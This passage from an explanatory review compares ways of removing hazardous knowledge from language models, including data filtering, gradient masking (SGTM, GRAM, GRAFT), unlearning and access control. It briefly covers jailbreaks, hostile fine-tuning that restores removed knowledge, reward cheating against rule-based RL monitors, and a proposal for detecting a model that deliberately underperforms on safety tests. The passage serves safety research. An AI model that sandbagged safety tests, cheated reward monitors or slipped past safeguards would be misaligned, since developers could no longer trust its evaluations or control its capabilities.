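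The monitors in the RL experiments were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use a language model, whose errors are harder to describe. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. Each RL task took a single response, so GRAFT has not been tested in RL on longer tasks, where a model has more opportunities to cheat.

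## What developers use and what each method requires

Gradient masking is still a research method, whether it is used to remove knowledge or behaviour. The removal method developers report using on released models is data filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as evidence that filtering is becoming more common.

### Filtering in practice

In 2025 OpenAI released a model whose weights anyone can download. According to its model card, the document that accompanies a release, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o too. She also called the large developers "incredibly secretive" about their training data and attributed this to competition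 and copyright risk.

Anthropic has published a much fuller account, though of an experiment rather than a product. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was to prompt a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written definition of harmful content. It had an F1 score of 0.96 on test documents but would have cost too much to run on the whole training set. They instead fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples, and it scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check, the hazardous-question score of the model trained on filtered text rose slightly above that of a model trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real training text.

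The chosen filter lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above guessing by 33%. Scores on ordinary science, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the medium-sized model had little hazardous knowledge even without filtering, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a leading model. The researchers left the effect of retraining to later work.

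Safety filtering does not always target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and lists tailored detection of individual harms as a future step. A developer's statement that it filters its data therefore does not show that its model lacks knowledge of weapons.

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of its production models used GRAM and that it was not sure any ever would. Later that month, in Anthropic's position on open-weights models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the research as a promising way to make downloadable models safer. AE Studio, where most of the GRAM researchers work, publicised the mention in an August press release (AE Studio, 2026) but did not announce any product that uses GRAM.

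### What a developer needs for each method

| Method | When to choose the target | Labels | Training cost | Works on an existing model | Version with the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Whole training set | One full run per version | No | Needs another run |
| Filtering, then adapters | Before training | Whole training set | One run, plus short fine-tuning | Only if its data were filtered | Yes, with adapters on |
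| SGTM | Before training | Reliable labels for part of the data | One run, somewhat less efficient | No | Yes, before deletion |
| GRAM | Before training | A label for each domain, though some can be missing | One run for all versions | No | Yes, with modules on |
| Unlearning by fine-tuning | At any time | A small sample of the subject | Little, but repeated for each version | Yes | Yes, the original model |
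| Unlearning, then distillation | At any time | A small sample of the subject | Up to 60–80% of retraining, in small models | Yes | Yes, the original model |
| Model editing | At any time | A list of facts | Very little | Yes | Yes, the original model |

Filtering is the easiest of the early methods to adopt because it changes only the data. O'Brien and colleagues searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms, a task that can be split across ordinary processors.

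A developer who filters too much can also correct the mistake. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could fairly efficiently train the model on the missing material later, while an attacker would still find this expensive. Shilov and colleagues are less optimistic, citing evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from seeing it throughout training. The adapters in the GRAM experiments did not show this weakness, but they only had to learn small domains.

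Methods that work on a finished model look better in almost every column of the table, but the table leaves out durability, which is their weakness. A little retraining reverses most unlearning done by fine-tuning. Distillation is more durable, but it requires nearly as much compute as a new training run.

### One training run for several kinds of user

A developer who fine-tunes or edits a model still has the original, so these methods also leave them with both a full and a restricted version. The advantage of masking is that one set of weights contains several versions, and each restricted version resists retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

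GRAM saves resources when running the models as well as when training them. To offer five versions through filtering or MaxEnt, a developer has to store and serve five complete models. Roland and colleagues point out that this is especially inefficient when some versions have few users. For example, a separate model for a handful of virology laboratories would be idle much of the time. With GRAM, the laboratories and the general public could share the core, and only the laboratories' requests would also use the virology module.

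The saving in training runs depends on how many combinations of knowledge real groups of users need, which may be two or three. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* notes that N categories allow 2^N combinations, so 16 categories would take 65,536 filtered training runs, but no developer would offer that many versions.

SGTM might be enough to produce two versions of a model. Shilov and colleagues tested whether the model before deletion could serve vetted users and the model after deletion could serve everyone else. The table converts their compute penalties on biology into the share of the baseline's compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

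| Model | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, default setting | 15% | 1% |
| SGTM, looser setting | 70% | 12% |
| Weak filter | Not applicable | 5% |

The default setting removed biology best but produced a poor model for vetted biologists. The looser setting, with more removable neurons and fewer blocked gradients, gave them a much better model and did little harm elsewhere. Before the deletion, that model had a 3% penalty on related sciences and was 1% ahead of the baseline on general knowledge. But by this measure, its public version kept more than twice as much biology as the weakly filtered model.

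Shilov and colleagues describe these findings as early and leave the search for the best setting to future work. They used the default setting in their retraining test. The looser setting lets biology text update parameters that stay in the model, so removal under that setting may be easier to reverse.

GRAM came closer to serving both groups well. With all four modules on at once, it lost little performance on core text and virology, while combined adapters lost a lot. The table gives the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues measured for the other three domains in the same test.

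| All four on | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Adapters | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The researchers report that GRAM's modules combine without loss of performance, but there was a small drop on core text, which developers should allow for. On Lisp, GRAM did no better than the adapters.

Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better than adapters. Their main results cover the core alone, each module by itself and all four modules together, which is six of the 16 possible combinations. A hospital that needed both virology and nuclear physics would use one of the other ten. Those ten probably work too, since the most demanding combination did, but a developer would have to test them.

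The essay also proposes that removable knowledge might help reveal whether a model deliberately does badly on safety tests. If a module held the model's information about those tests, a developer could reduce the module's contribution in steps and watch how the model's behaviour changes. The proposal is speculative because the large masking experiments have isolated topics and languages, not knowledge of this kind.

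### Hosted models and released weights

The developer of a hosted model can restrict knowledge without removing it, because users never hold the weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and sent these to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests (Toohey, 2026, *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*).

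The developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Within days of the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its companion, Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards). ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this, but said no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

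For a hosted model, gradient masking would add a safeguard beyond the classifiers. A jailbreak might get the model to answer a question about virology, but with the virology module off, the model would have less knowledge to draw on. The developer would still have to check users' identities, since anyone who got into a vetted laboratory's account could use the module too.

Once a developer releases the weights, it loses these controls. Users can run the model without any classifier, retrain it, and keep copies that the developer cannot recall. O'Brien and colleagues note that safeguards added after training have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Knowledge that is missing from the weights is harder to restore, so removal is more valuable for released models than for hosted ones. If the developer used gradient masking, it must delete the modules that hold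 the unwanted knowledge before releasing the weights.

Roland and colleagues' results suggest that a masked model could be released in this way, at least if the attacker has little text. At 5 billion parameters and with complete labels, retraining on about half a million tokens per domain raised GRAM's forget ratio only from 0.42 to 0.45, about the same as for filtering. In a model of 400 million parameters with half the labels missing, the ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.76, while the filtered model stayed at 0.85. GRAM therefore kept only about a third of its lead over filtering. Retraining had a similar effect on a GRAM model of the same size with complete labels, raising its ratio from 0.52 to 0.72 on three of the four domains, so the loss of most of the lead does not mean that the core of the model with missing labels held a great deal of hidden knowledge.

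Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive and an author of the GRAM paper, says in the company's press release that the model "behaved as if it never learned that information". The comparison with filtering supports this claim only when the labels are complete and the attacks are small.

Filtering is the simpler choice for a developer who has good labels and plans to release only one restricted model, and a commenter on the essay makes a similar argument. Masking makes more sense for a developer who wants to release the restricted version and also host the full one for vetted users.

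### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly made the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Their chosen threshold avoided a significant loss, but the model also kept two thirds of its lead over guessing on the hazardous questions. Masking may be no better at separating the two kinds of knowledge, but it can limit the loss to public users, because vetted users keep the module and lose little. Filtering makes the model worse for everyone.

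*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises a related difficulty with dual-use knowledge. A developer mainly cares about what the model does for a user, and the same fact about a virus can help a doctor or an attacker. But the developer has to decide whether to filter out that fact without knowing who will ask about it. The paper still considers filtering safer, because the safeguards that could take the user into account are too easy to defeat.

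It is also unclear how instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would affect the separation in a masked model. If all the modules were on during instruction tuning, the core could learn to rely on them or pick up restricted knowledge from the example answers. If they were all off, the modules might work poorly with the changed core. Tuning each version separately would avoid both problems but would produce several sets of weights, which GRAM was meant to avoid.

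GRAFT applied masking during reinforcement learning itself, but it is only a partial answer because it removed behaviour rather than knowledge. Current training procedures also have many stages at which something could go wrong. For example, the developer of Beam trained one model for capability and another for safety, then combined them by distillation. A developer using a masked model would have to decide at each stage which modules to switch on and which parameters to update.

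This adds to a third problem, the complexity of production training. Roland and colleagues say that GRAM would take significant effort to implement and that leading developers may prefer to avoid it. The training software has to sort text by domain, switch modules on and off, and run a separate optimizer for each part. Settings that work on small test models may not work on larger ones, as GRAM's anomalous result at 5 billion parameters illustrates. Developers might discover an error in the settings only after an expensive run. Masking is worth this trouble mainly when the alternative is several full training runs, or when the labels are too poor for filtering.

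A developer may also discover a hazard only after training, when it is too late to filter or mask it. Developers can prepare for this by choosing broad domains at the start, such as all of virology, so that a newly recognised danger is likely to fall inside an existing module. If a module proves too broad and holds harmless knowledge, the developer can switch it back on, whereas a filtered model would need more training. If a danger falls outside every module, the developer can still fine-tune the model, and in the small ERA experiment RMU worked better on a masked model than on an ordinary one. The developer of a hosted model can also add a classifier for the new danger. Developers cannot apply either measure to copies of a released model that users have already downloaded.

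Finally, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic decided this by writing rules for its classifiers to follow. The researchers tried two versions of the rules for the prompted classifier and concluded that harm may be hard to define in a simple prompt. Other developers could choose differently, and the methods would work for subjects that have little to do with weapons. SGTM removed knowledge from Wikipedia's military articles as effectively as knowledge from its biology articles. The essay's 16 categories include manipulation techniques, the names and roles of a laboratory's employees, and the model's knowledge that it is an AI.

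Refusals and classifiers also require a developer to decide what to withhold, but the developer can revise them after complaints. Users can usually see that a model has declined to answer, whereas a gap in its knowledge is harder to notice. Publishing the rules would help outsiders judge them, though a detailed list of dangerous topics could also help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their data because they filtered a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. Access control makes the decision about what to remove less drastic, because some people can still use the knowledge, but the developer then has to decide who gets access.
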